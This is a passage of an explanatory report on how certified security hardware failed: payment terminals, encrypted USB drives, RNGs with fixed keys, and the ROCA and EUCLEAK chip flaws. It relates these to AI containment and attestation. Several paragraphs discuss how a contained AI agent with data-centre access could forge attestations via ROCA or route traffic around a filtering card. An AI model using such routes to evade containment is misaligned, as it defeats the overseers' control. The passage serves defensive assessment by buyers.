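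The researchers had sent their findings to all the parties in November 2007. Visa never acknowledged them, and Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred them to APACS, Visa and GCHQ. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in service, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods.

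APACS also said that earlier evaluations "did not identify any specific vulnerabilities in the devices that required additional mitigation". The laboratory may have missed the weakness, or found it and judged it tolerable, and only the secret report could show which. It was also hard for anyone to discipline the laboratory, because APACS said the laboratory's licence was a matter for the scheme that had registered it but refused to say which country's scheme that was.

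APACS said that the number of compromised terminals in Britain was "minimal". By late 2009, a court had convicted one defendant of a £2 million fraud that used tampered terminals and could have taken a further £16 million. The conviction does not show that criminals used this particular weakness, but it makes APACS's reassurance harder to accept. The weakness was already known in the industry. A survey of terminal security, apparently carried out mostly in 2005 with help from Ingenico engineers, had described the same classes of vulnerability.

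Drimer and colleagues doubt that any small, cheap terminal could protect the connection between card and terminal. The laboratories may therefore have been testing against a requirement that no such terminal could meet, but in that case they should have failed the product. A buyer who sees a cheap device pass a very demanding requirement should ask how the laboratory tested that requirement.

### Encrypted USB drives

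In late 2009 the German security testing firm SySS announced in *Kryptografisch sicher?* that it had cracked a hardware-encrypted SanDisk USB drive validated to FIPS 140-2. Drives from Verbatim and Kingston had the same flaw. Companies and government agencies bought such drives so that a thief could not read the files on them.

The drives encrypted their contents with AES, a standard cipher, using a strong 256-bit key. SySS did not break the cipher but found a flaw in the password check. NIST's *CVE-2010-0227*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that a program on the host computer checked the password for Verbatim's drives, when the drive's own hardware should have checked it. NIST's *CVE-2010-0224* records the same flaw for SanDisk, and CIRCL's *CVE-2010-0221* (2010) for three Kingston models. Anyone holding one of these drives could therefore read everything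 on it without the password.

News reports differ on which drives had a FIPS validation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all of them were validated at Level 2, while Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists the Kingston models among the drives without a validation.

| Vendor | Affected drives | FIPS 140-2 validation | Response |
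|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | Cruzer Enterprise, including the FIPS Edition | FIPS Edition | Software update |
| Verbatim | Corporate Secure, including the FIPS Edition | FIPS Edition | Software update |
| Kingston | DataTraveler BlackBox, Secure Privacy Edition and Elite Privacy Edition | Reports conflict | Recall and replacement |

### How the module could be sound and the drive insecure

Route Fifty reported that NIST's first response was to place the fault in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module NIST had validated. As with Fortanix's key module, the validation stops at the module's boundary. The module in a drive can generate a strong key, never release it, and encrypt every file correctly, but if a program outside the boundary authorises decryption, whoever controls that program can read the files.

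A careful buyer could sometimes see this limit in the public listing. For example, NIST's *Certificate #938* for an Imation drive states that files on the drive's built-in CD partition "are excluded from the validation". SanDisk's drive had a similar partition, which held its login software.

However, NIST's explanation may understate the hardware's flaws. In *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a news account that every drive of the same type unlocked in response to the same message, whatever the owner's password. Such a drive does not check who the user is, although Level 2 requires operators to log in by role. Either the module's boundary excluded this check, or the laboratory failed to notice that the check verified nothing.

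NIST's *Certificate #929* (2008) adds to the doubt. It describes a Kingston module for USB drives that provides user authentication "independent of the host software and hardware", which is the property the broken drives lacked. The listing doesn't name the drives that contained the module, so it may not apply to the recalled ones. But the module's firmware versions include 6.612, and SanDisk's drive also ran a version 6.612. The vendors may have shared a design, which would explain why three brands had the same flaw.

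SanDisk's drive also had a full Common Criteria certificate, issued about three months before the news broke. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) certified the FIPS Edition at EAL 2 with an added requirement on fixing flaws. According to this report, the password goes to the drive, whose software compares it with a stored reference, but NIST's vulnerability entry contradicts this.

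The same report helps to explain how the evaluators could have missed the problem. The evaluation physically covered only the drive's circuit board, not the host computer or Windows. The evaluators tested the drive's programming interface with a development kit made for older devices, and hardware differences prevented them from testing the login and logout functions that way. This left a gap in the testing of the password check, the function that mattered most to a buyer. The scheme disclosed the gap in a published section on scope, which anyone could have read before buying. It also warned that certification "is not a guarantee of freedom from security vulnerabilities".

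A containment product could repeat the drives' mistake if a card enforces decisions that software on the host makes. For example, a card might allow traffic only from approved agents but rely on the host to report which agent is running. A buyer should find out which component makes each security decision and check that it is inside the evaluated boundary.

### How the drive makers responded

SanDisk (2010) attributed the flaw to the application on the host computer and supplied an update. Verbatim did the same and said that the device hardware was not affected. Buyers had reason to ask whether these updates also changed what the drive itself would accept, because a thief has no reason to install the owner's update.

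A Kingston manager told the news site ZDNet UK that the encryption in its secure USB drives was sound and that there was "a small loophole regarding the processing of the password", according to Silicon UK's *Kingston Admits To Secure USB Drive Flaw*. Yet Kingston (2010) offered customers replacement drives with a "newer and stronger security architecture", which suggests the problem was more than a minor fault in a program on the host computer. CIO's *Kingston recalls some USB drives due to security flaw* reports that the company would not discuss specifics because anything it said might help other attackers.

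HotHardware's *Kingston To Replace Select Flash Drives For Improved Security* reported that owners of the BlackBox model received another FIPS-certified drive. Owners could not tell from the replacement's certificate alone whether the password check had moved into the hardware. NIST said it was investigating whether its certification process needed to change.

### Random number generators with a published weakness

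In the third case, the weakness was inside the part of the product that had been evaluated, and some vendors had described it in public documents. Devices make their secret encryption keys from unpredictable numbers, which the X9.31 generator was designed to produce. The generator was based on a 1985 design and appeared in some form on US government lists of approved generators from 1992 until January 2016. It uses its own secret key, which stays the same while it runs. In 1998, cryptographers pointed out that anyone who learns this key can work out the generator's past and future output.

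NIST's description of the generator did not specify how vendors should create or store this key. A vendor could comply with the standard and still put the same key in every unit it sold, and anyone who took one unit apart might find it.

To get a FIPS validation, a vendor must publish a security policy that describes the product's cryptography and how it handles keys. For *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (2018), Cohney, Green and Heninger read the policies of 288 vendors whose products used the X9.31 random number generator. Of these vendors, 127 did not mention the generator's key, and 149 described a method that the researchers counted as safe. The remaining 12, with 40 product lines between them, described a key that appeared to be fixed. Vocera's policy described the key as "hard-coded in the module", and Cisco's as "statically stored in the code".

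The researchers could obtain the software of only one of the 12, Fortinet's FortiOS version 4, which runs on firewalls and on gateways for virtual private networks (encrypted links between offices or remote workers). Its policy used one of the vaguer phrases, "generated external to the module". The key was a test value that NIST had printed in its own validation documents. With this key, Cohney and colleagues could decrypt a connection in seconds just by observing the traffic. Their scan of the internet found more than 25,000 vulnerable machines, probably a small fraction of the total. Fortinet patched version 4.3 in November 2016, more than five and a half years after its release in March 2011.

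A laboratory that tested only the generator's output would not have found this flaw, because the numbers look random to anyone without the key. Cohney and colleagues argue that the laboratories should have caught it from the security policies, which they had to review anyway. NIST told the researchers that the problems with laboratory validation included conflicts of interest and the skill and workload of laboratory staff. It was moving towards automated testing, and in 2016 it had introduced a five-year limit on validations. The time limit helps remove old products, but automated tests would need to examine how a product creates its keys to catch a flaw like this one.

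Most of the other vendors could not or did not clear the matter up:

- Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its policy but could not find the source code to check. The affected software had already reached the end of its support.
- BeCrypt replied that the only fixed key in its module was for self-tests, and that its newer version no longer used X9.31.
- ViaSat's American branch had no record of the product, and its British branch did not reply.
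- The rest sent no substantive answer.

Cisco's reply shows that a certificate can outlast the vendor's ability to investigate the product. Containment hardware may stay in use for years, so a buyer should ask the vendor to keep the source code and build records for as long as the hardware is in service.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

A single certified product broken through a simple flaw shows that certification does not rule out such flaws. It is much weaker evidence of how many certified products have them, because researchers do not choose their targets at random and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

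The failure of both terminals in the study by Drimer and colleagues is only limited evidence that weak terminals were common. If one approved terminal in twenty were this weak, two picked at random would both fail only once in 400 attempts (0.05² = 0.0025). That calculation overstates the evidence here because Drimer and colleagues already suspected a problem, and both terminals depended on the same unencrypted connection to the card, so the two failures are closer to one observation. Vendors had offered more than 200 types of terminal in Europe, and this was the first open evaluation of any of them.

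The random number study began with a defined group of vendors, but its 12 out of 288, about 4%, is not a failure rate either. The true rate could be higher, since 127 vendors disclosed nothing about the key. It could also be lower, since the researchers confirmed the flaw in only one product. Neopost, one of the 12, stored its key in tamper-protected memory, and an attack would be quite difficult if each device had a different key.

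Case reports also miss the flaws that evaluators found and vendors fixed before certification, because the public seldom hears of them. Measuring the benefit of certification would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones. The USB drives allow a small comparison of this kind, because SanDisk and Verbatim sold both FIPS-validated and ordinary editions. Both editions had the flaw, so validation made no difference to whether a thief could read the files. But these drives had only Level 2 validations, and SanDisk's Common Criteria certificate covered only attackers of basic strength, so their failure is weak evidence about products that evaluators have examined in much greater depth.

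## Security chips certified at high levels and broken years later

The chips in passports, bank cards and computers go through much deeper evaluations than the USB drives did, including attacks by specialists with laboratory equipment. Independent researchers have found serious flaws in these chips too. In the five cases below, published between 2017 and 2024, the flaw was in cryptographic code that came with a certified chip, so a narrow evaluation scope explains much less here than it did for the drives.

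These chips matter for AI containment because they often hold the key that signs attestations. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false attestations that pass every check.

### ROCA

Many security chips sign documents and decrypt messages with RSA, which uses a pair of keys. The chip picks two large prime numbers at random and multiplies them. The product becomes part of the public key, which anyone may see. The chip derives the private key from the primes, and this key should never leave the chip. RSA is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from the product.

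The key-generation library on many of Infineon's chips broke this condition. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, explains in *UPDATE RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017) that the library built primes in a special form to save time. Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *ROCA* (2017) that an outsider could exploit this form to compute the private key from the public key alone, without touching the device. Every RSA key the library generated had this form, even though the chip's random number generator worked properly.

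Breaking a 1,024-bit key cost at most $76 in rented computing, and breaking a 2,048-bit key cost at most about $40,000. The average cost was half the maximum. Breaking a 4,096-bit key remained impractical. According to CERT-EU, an ordinary computer should need several quadrillion years to break a properly made 2,048-bit key.

The library had been in devices certified at Common Criteria EAL 5+ and under FIPS 140-2 since at least 2012, so the flaw remained for at least five years. *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification*, by Matyáš, one of the discoverers, reports that vulnerable devices from 2007 also turned up. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimates the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more, while *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), from the Estonian Information System Authority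 (RIA), gives a figure of at least a billion chips.

The researchers found the flaw without opening a chip or reading a confidential document. They had collected more than 60 million key pairs from 16 types of smartcard and 22 software libraries, and the keys from Infineon's chips had an odd statistical pattern. The evaluation laboratories had Infineon's design documents and were much better placed to notice, but none did. Matyáš says this is likely because evaluators examined the random numbers that went into key generation and the chip's use of the finished key, but seem to have skipped the step in between, where the chip turns random numbers into primes. He adds that key generation has since received more scrutiny in certification.

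### Estonia's late warning

Estonia depended on the affected chips more than any other country. Its identity card lets people sign contracts, use nearly 5,000 public and private services, and vote online. Simply revoking the cards would have disrupted health records, tax services and the exchange of government documents, according to a thesis based on interviews with 41 closely involved experts (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020, *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*).

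The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Infineon's customers began to contact the researchers in mid-May. On 20 June an Austrian e-health provider sent an incident report to all EU members. The report named the company that had put the card platform together, not Infineon, and Estonia did not recognise its own cards in the description.

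Estonia learned of the problem on 30 August, seven months after Infineon did, when the researchers e-mailed the general address of its computer emergency team. They had just noticed that newly issued Estonian cards still had vulnerable keys. Online voting for the 15 October local elections was due to start on 5 October. The government disclosed the problem on 5 September, and RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000.

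Whether anyone had warned Estonia earlier is disputed. Andreas Lehmann, director of the local representative of the card's manufacturer, Gemalto, wrote on LinkedIn that he had warned two Estonian authorities on 15 June. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas denied this, ERR News' *Ratas* reports, and pointed out that the contract required such warnings to be written and digitally signed. RIA later concluded that both the vendors and the international notification system had failed Estonia.

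The electoral committee decided on 6 September to go ahead with online voting. EKRE, a political party, appealed, and the Supreme Court rejected the appeal because an attack large enough to affect the result would cost too much, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections*. Experts had estimated that breaking every affected card would cost about €60 billion, a figure that ERR News' *Survey* repeats.

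That total is €80,000 a card. On 16 October, the day after the election, the researchers published an average cost of about $20,000 per 2,048-bit key. At that price, 10,000 stolen votes would have cost $200 million, so the court's reasoning was sound for the country as a whole. It was weaker for a small council where 50 votes might decide a seat, because 50 keys would have cost about $1 million. A thief or spy who wants to impersonate one person needs only one key.

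The official assessment then changed within three weeks. According to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, the police, who issue the cards, saw no reason to suspend them on 16 October. A week later two other cryptographers, Lange and Bernstein, announced a faster attack, found in three days without seeing the full paper. Matyáš puts the improvement at 25%, though CERT-EU thought it could exceed tenfold in some cases. The full paper came out on 30 October, and on 3 November Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards.

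Estonia recovered well because its ID cards contained a second cryptographic library. Owners could install an update from home that switched the cards from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography. By the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). RIA knew of no case of anyone misusing a card through the flaw.

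A separate fault in the Estonian cards shows that a chip certificate gives no protection against a manufacturer that bypasses the chip. The contract required each card's chip to generate its own private key, but a researcher noticed that some public keys did not match the pattern of keys made on the chip. Somebody had generated those keys elsewhere and loaded them onto the cards. ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA* reports that Estonia cancelled about 12,500 certificates and demanded €152 million from Gemalto, which denied any breach of contract.

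### Finding the affected certificates

After the disclosure, buyers worldwide had to find out whether their products contained the library. A free tool from the researchers who found the flaw could identify a weak key pair from its public key. Most flaws can't be detected this way, so buyers have to rely on documents.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the certificate database of the same name, tested how well this works. Searching the official Common Criteria website for the library's name returned 3 certificates, and searching for its version number returned 32. The researchers' software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. A reference usually, but not always, means that one product contains the other, so some of the 119 products may be unaffected.

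They also checked whether Estonia could have worked out its exposure from the Austrian report. The two card products in the report led to two certified Infineon chips, which led to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's was not among them, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same library. To find it, somebody would have had to realise that the library was the common factor and search again from every chip that contained it. The public vulnerability database did not help much either, because its entry at first covered only the security chips in computers, not smartcards.

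### EUCLEAK

In 2017 the obvious remedy for ROCA was to switch from RSA to elliptic-curve keys, as Estonia did. CERT/CC, the American coordination centre for software flaws, suggested this in *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017). The advice was sensible, but Infineon's elliptic-curve code also had a flaw, which nobody had yet found.

In *EUCLEAK*, a report from the French security company NinjaLab, Roche (2024) showed that an Infineon chip leaked information about its private key through electromagnetic emissions while it signed. He recovered the key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug in to prove their identity when logging in to websites. With the key, an attacker could make a working copy of the device. All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 had the flaw. Roche also observed the leak in two newer Infineon products, including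 a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and helps check what software a computer loads. He did not test passports or identity cards.

Unlike ROCA, this attack requires physical access to the device. The attacker must open the case and needs expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill. The measurements take a few minutes, and the computing then takes about a day.

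According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the top grades of vulnerability analysis. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a conference talk that updated the report, puts the count at 77 certification reports on 18 chips. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, all 77 would have missed it only about 2% of the time (0.95^77 ≈ 0.02). Either the chance was much smaller or the evaluations were far from independent, and both are plausible. Many of the reports renewed the certificate of a chip that had already passed, and an evaluator has little reason to re-examine code from scratch when it has passed many times. A buyer should therefore count a long series of certificates for the same code as little more than one examination.

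Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey) and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware on 6 May. Infineon had a working patch by 26 July. As far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published on 3 September, so for a time buyers could not get a chip that was both patched and certified.

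Germany's BSI then issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected firmware (BSI-DSZ-CC-1244-2024 to 1246-2024), according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. It also announced that official German documents did not use the affected combination of chip and library. In 2017, Yubico had replaced YubiKeys with the ROCA flaw free of charge. This time it considered the risk low and wanted to decide case by case whether to replace older YubiKeys, and early reports in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* suggested that it was refusing individual customers.

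According to Roche, Infineon had made no public statement by March 2025. He listed twelve certificates issued for Infineon chips since the disclosure and marked nine of them "Vulnerable ECC Library". The label does not show whether a certificate covers the flawed code or warns users against it, so a buyer has to read each certification report. He knew of corrected library versions for three of the four affected chip families, but of none for the oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a request led the security company NCC Group to work on reproducing the attack.

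### TPM-Fail, Minerva and the Google Titan key

TPM-Fail, published in 2019, showed that the time several TPMs took to produce an elliptic-curve signature depended on secret values, so an attacker who measured it could recover the private key. One of the affected chips, made by STMicroelectronics, had both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certification. Its French certificate dated from 2018, so the flaw became public about a year after the evaluation.

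The Minerva flaws, also from 2019, leaked keys in the same way from other products, including a smartcard called Athena IDProtect, whose certificate was seven years old. The card used a separately certified cryptographic toolbox from the chip maker Atmel, with one set of functions that resisted such leaks and a faster set that did not. Atmel's security target described this difference. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the discoverers think the card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. If so, the toolbox worked as documented, and the failure was in the evaluation of the finished card, which should have caught the mistake.

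In 2021, before EUCLEAK, NinjaLab found a similar weakness in the Google Titan key, a login device like the YubiKey. Its NXP chip leaked the private key through its emissions during signing. An attacker needed the device for about ten hours, compared with minutes for EUCLEAK. The flawed library had a German certificate from 2010. In another talk titled *EUCLEAK*, Roche notes that NXP's chip family was last certified in 2015, so Google's key relied on a chip whose most recent evaluation was about six years old.

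### How far the defence of certification holds

For ordinary users, the expense of these attacks is a good defense of certification. NinjaLab itself advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because the devices protect against fake login pages, a far more common threat than a thief with an electromagnetic probe.

The answer is weaker for AI containment, where it depends on the adversary. A contained agent could not carry out EUCLEAK by itself because it has no physical access to the chip. But ROCA required only a public key and computing power, and an agent with access to a data centre might have both. If the adversary is the machine's owner, it already has physical access, and the $20,000 needed to break a key is trivial compared with the price of an AI server. A government that wanted to fake attestations about a secret training run could easily afford either attack.

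EUCLEAK also shows how far an attack's score can fall after publication. Roche's project took more than two years, with long pauses, which would put it at 25 points or more on the general scale for attack potential. The chips may therefore have met their stated standard when he began. Repeating the attack with his report in hand adds no points for time or knowledge. It still scores 6 for expertise, 4 for specialised equipment and perhaps 4 for access. The total of 14 is well below what a chip at either of the top two grades should withstand. These totals are only a rough guide, since smartcards have their own scale.

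Outsiders found all five flaws, and the repairs began only after they reported them. None began because of the laboratories' regular re-evaluations. A second defence of certification is that the system did then repair the flaws. Infineon had a patch for EUCLEAK about three months after Roche's message, and BSI certified corrected TPMs the same year. However, outsiders work at a disadvantage, since the industry shares specifications and newer chips only under confidentiality agreements. Matyáš argues that certification to some extent rewards this secrecy. The scoring supports his argument, because a product gains points when an attack requires confidential knowledge of its design.

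Evaluations are not guaranteed to find unknown flaws, and BSI's certificates explicitly disclaim any warranty. This is a fair defence of the laboratories over EUCLEAK, at least in the early years. Roche believes he was the first to attack the type of calculation involved through a chip's emissions, and other researchers had treated it as safe. The defence is less convincing after 2019, when TPM-Fail and Minerva showed that elliptic-curve signing could leak keys through its timing. Infineon's chips had a timing leak in the same kind of signature, yet they continued to pass evaluations for another five years. The defence hardly works for ROCA, because the security of every RSA key depended on how a chip chose its primes, and evaluators could have asked about that without foreseeing a new kind of attack.

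### One component in many certified products

Each of these flaws affected many products because chip makers reuse the same cryptographic code across their range and sell the chips to other manufacturers. CERT/CC lists 13 companies affected by ROCA, including Microsoft, Google, Dell and Lenovo. Their customers could compare products from several brands, all with good certificates, and get keys with the same weakness from any of them.

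Discoverers usually identify only some of the affected certificates. Janovsky and colleagues found more by following the references between them:

| Flaw | Certificates the discoverers identified | Further certificates found later |
|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | 1 | 5 with matching firmware versions |
| Minerva | 2 | 32 that refer to the vulnerable toolbox and may be affected |
| Google Titan key | 11 | 15 that refer to the vulnerable library, mostly for electronic passports |

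The last column lists products that may be vulnerable. A passport that contains the NXP library may never call the flawed function, and only its manufacturer or a laboratory can check whether it does.

Shared code also undermines the usual argument for several layers of protection. Suppose a buyer installs two containment devices, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, both devices fail together in 1 case in 10,000. But if both use the same cryptographic library and most of the 1% comes from that library, they fail together in nearly 1 case in 100, and the second device adds almost no protection. This can happen even when the devices have different brands and separate certificates, so the buyer has to know which cryptographic library and version each one uses.

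News of a flaw has to pass down the same chain of suppliers. BSI told heise online that manufacturers who use certified parts inform their own customers where necessary, since the makers of the parts do not generally deal with the final user. Estonia's experience shows what happens when a supplier does not pass on the warning. A buyer with a list of libraries and versions can check each new disclosure against it without waiting for a supplier.

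The list is of little use to a buyer who cannot act on it. Estonia could suspend its cards without cancelling them, update them remotely and switch to a second kind of cryptography already on the chip. A containment device whose attestation key is fixed at the factory might allow none of this, so its owner would have to replace the hardware or keep trusting a key that others could copy. Before installing many devices, buyers should ask the vendor to demonstrate a change of keys and algorithm on a working one.

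## What studies of many certificates, and of evaluators' work, have found

Case reports show that certified products can have serious flaws, but not how common such flaws are or whether deeper evaluation prevents them. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic have studied these questions using the public records of thousands of certificates. Patel instead catalogued what goes wrong during evaluations.

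### How many certified products have known flaws

For the study behind the sec-certs database, Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones, most of which had expired. Their software searched for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of known flaws. It accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product names were very similar. When two researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

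The software found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of the archived ones (7.4%). The true shares are probably higher. Only 684 certificates (13%) matched any product name in the database, so the software could not find flaws in the rest, and vendors and researchers do not report every flaw to the database. However, some matches are wrong, and the software also counted flaws in parts of products outside the evaluation, both of which inflate the shares.

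Of the 684 products that matched entries in the database, 362 (53%) had a known vulnerability. The rate for certified products in general is probably lower, because a product often enters the database only when someone reports a flaw in it. Based on this study, the true rate could therefore fall anywhere in a very wide range.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities became public before the product's certification and 59% afterwards. The certified version may have contained patches for the earlier ones that the public documents do not mention, so they do not prove that evaluators passed products with known vulnerabilities. The later ones are flaws that the evaluators missed, judged too hard to exploit, or never looked for because they lay outside the evaluation boundary.

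Known vulnerabilities seldom seem to end a certificate early. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, and only 2 of these had a known vulnerability. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a product with an active certificate has no known vulnerabilities, and should search the vulnerability database for the product and each of its components.

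Most of the flaws were of ordinary kinds, and the most common was buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The eight most common types in an earlier study of open-source software were all among the fifteen most common here. Evaluation evidently does not eliminate everyday programming errors, though it may reduce them.

### Assurance levels and known flaws

If deeper evaluation works, products at higher assurance levels should have fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of products by assurance level matches their ranking by vulnerabilities. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that neither helps predict the other. The researchers counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the product's certificate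 was valid, and measured severity on a standard scale of 0 to 10.

They ran the same test on individual assurance requirements, such as the grade of vulnerability analysis. The table shows some of the results.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
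| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Handling of reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products at higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities, but not fewer of them. The link with severity is modest, with a correlation of magnitude 0.28, which means that products' ranking by assurance level accounts for about 8% (0.28²) of the variation in their ranking by severity. The assurance level is therefore a poor guide to how severe the flaws in any one product will be.

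The correlations with the number of vulnerabilities are near zero partly because more than nine in ten products had no known vulnerability. Those products all shared the same rank, which limits how strong any correlation could be. The severity results avoid this problem because they include only products with a known vulnerability, but that leaves a small sample. The published correlation and significance for the assurance level imply roughly 200 products.

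These findings don't show that deeper evaluation makes flaws milder. Vendors choose their assurance level, and those that choose a high one may have better engineers or simpler products. The level also depends on the country. The United States has stopped using the levels, and the database's list of certificates, sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, shows a June 2026 American certificate for the software on Juniper's network switches as EAL 1. A comparison of low and high levels may therefore be partly a comparison of American and European certificates.

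The last row of the table shows that products whose vendors had committed to stricter handling of reported flaws had slightly more known vulnerabilities. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, but their published figures imply that a test for positive ones would have found this correlation significant (p ≈ 0.006). The most likely explanation is that vendors with a good process for handling flaws also publish more of them. A containment vendor with no entries in the database may therefore have a secure product, or may not report its flaws.

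This problem is worst for smartcards and similar chips, and Janovsky and colleagues left them out of the analysis. They had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in this category, ROCA and the Google Titan flaw, which affected 23 certificates. The smartcard industry does not mainly report flaws through the public database. Including these products would have added more than 1,700 certificates, nearly all at EAL 4 or above and nearly all without a recorded flaw, which would have overstated the benefit of high levels.

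Excluding smartcards and chips was sensible, but it removed the products that evaluators examine most deeply. These products account for 32.8% of all certificates, according to sec-certs' statistics page, *Common Criteria*. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that they account for 72% of active certificates at EAL 4 or above. The correlations therefore come mainly from products such as firewalls, operating systems and printers. They offer some guidance about a network card that filters an agent's traffic, but not about the security chip that holds its attestation key.

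The remaining gaps could distort the result in either direction. If vendors of products evaluated at high levels report fewer of their flaws, those levels will seem more effective than they are. Random matching errors push the correlations towards zero, which could hide a real benefit.

### What happens to a certificate after a flaw

A vendor can make minor changes to a certified product without a new evaluation. It sends the scheme an analysis of the change, and the scheme publishes a short maintenance report but keeps the analysis confidential. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability, and three kinds of response troubled them:

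- One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the user guidance to keep it switched off.
- Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before it.
- Several argued that the vulnerability lay outside the target of evaluation, with the reasoning in the confidential analysis.

These examples come from a small sample. *Vulnerability analysis*, sec-certs' notes on the code for the study, reports about 40 certificates with both a known vulnerability and a maintenance update. Most of the other vendors may have patched their products without updating the certificate, or had a newer version certified, but the public record usually does not show which.

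The argument about scope should worry buyers of containment hardware. For example, if a flaw in the host's software let an agent send traffic around the card, the vendor could correctly say the flaw was outside the card's boundary, and the certificate would remain valid even though containment had failed.

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues also found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the scope of the certificate instead of fixing the flaw. This can be justified, for example when nobody can update the component. But a buyer who sees only the new certificate may assume that the vendor fixed the flaw. Comparing the old and new security targets would show whether the vendor removed anything from the certificate's scope.

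Most of *Chain of trust* is about products built from other certified products. The researchers labelled 400 references between certificates by hand and trained software to classify the rest, with an error rate of about 10%. By November 2023, the ten components that the most products depended on, all of them chips, affected 23% of valid smartcard certificates. Matyas and Svenda, two of the researchers, put this share at 16% in slides from March 2026 covering 5,780 products.

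A component's certificate can also be old or expired by the time another product relies on it. German and Dutch rules require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. The 2024 study found references older than that in 23% of German cases and 1% of Dutch ones, though some schemes may have made reassessments without publishing them. In Germany, eight certificates for versions of the KoCoBox, which connects medical practices to the national health network, relied on a smartcard whose certificate had been archived. The latest of the eight was issued almost three years after the archiving. A buyer can catch such cases by looking up the date and status of every component's certificate.

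The correlations have not had a similar update. The group's publication list, sec-certs' *Research*, includes a 2025 article that extends the work on references but no new study of assurance levels and vulnerabilities. An October 2026 talk by Demircan and Matyas (2026), *Investigating cryptography deployments in security certified products with sec-certs*, examined what public documents show about the cryptographic libraries inside certified products, which is information buyers lacked after ROCA.

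### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Studies of certificates cannot show what evaluators did before reaching a verdict. Patel, who evaluated network and server products, sorts what can go wrong into nine classes.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor draws the boundary too wide or too narrow, or leaves security functions to the environment |
| Profile conformance | The product lacks something its protection profile requires |
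| Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target |
| Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot show that borrowed algorithms, randomness or key deletion meet the requirements |
| Functional testing | Evaluators test some functions less because they are hard to reach |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack |
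| User guidance | The instructions do not lead to the evaluated configuration, or nobody reads them |
| Drift | The product and its settings change after certification |

Patel traces seven of the nine to choices made by the people who build and sell the product, often long before the laboratory receives it. The other two, limited vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the way certification works, so a careful vendor can reduce but not remove them.

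This evidence comes from one evaluator at one laboratory, working under the American scheme between 2019 and 2021, and Patel gives no frequencies. Confidentiality rules also prevented Patel from describing any client's product. The test instructions have changed since Patel cited version 2.2. ND iTC (2025), the technical community that writes the profile for network devices, published version 4.0 in November 2025. Published documents support Patel's points about scope, vulnerability analysis and drift fairly well, but the points about functional testing and evidence rest more on Patel's own experience.

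Many small exclusions from an evaluation's scope can add up. An evaluation might assume that the login server is sound, the management network is private and the time server is reliable. Each assumption may be reasonable, but together they could leave little of the containment for evaluators to test. A buyer can list every function that keeps the agent contained and mark each one as tested or assumed.

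### Testing failures and refusals

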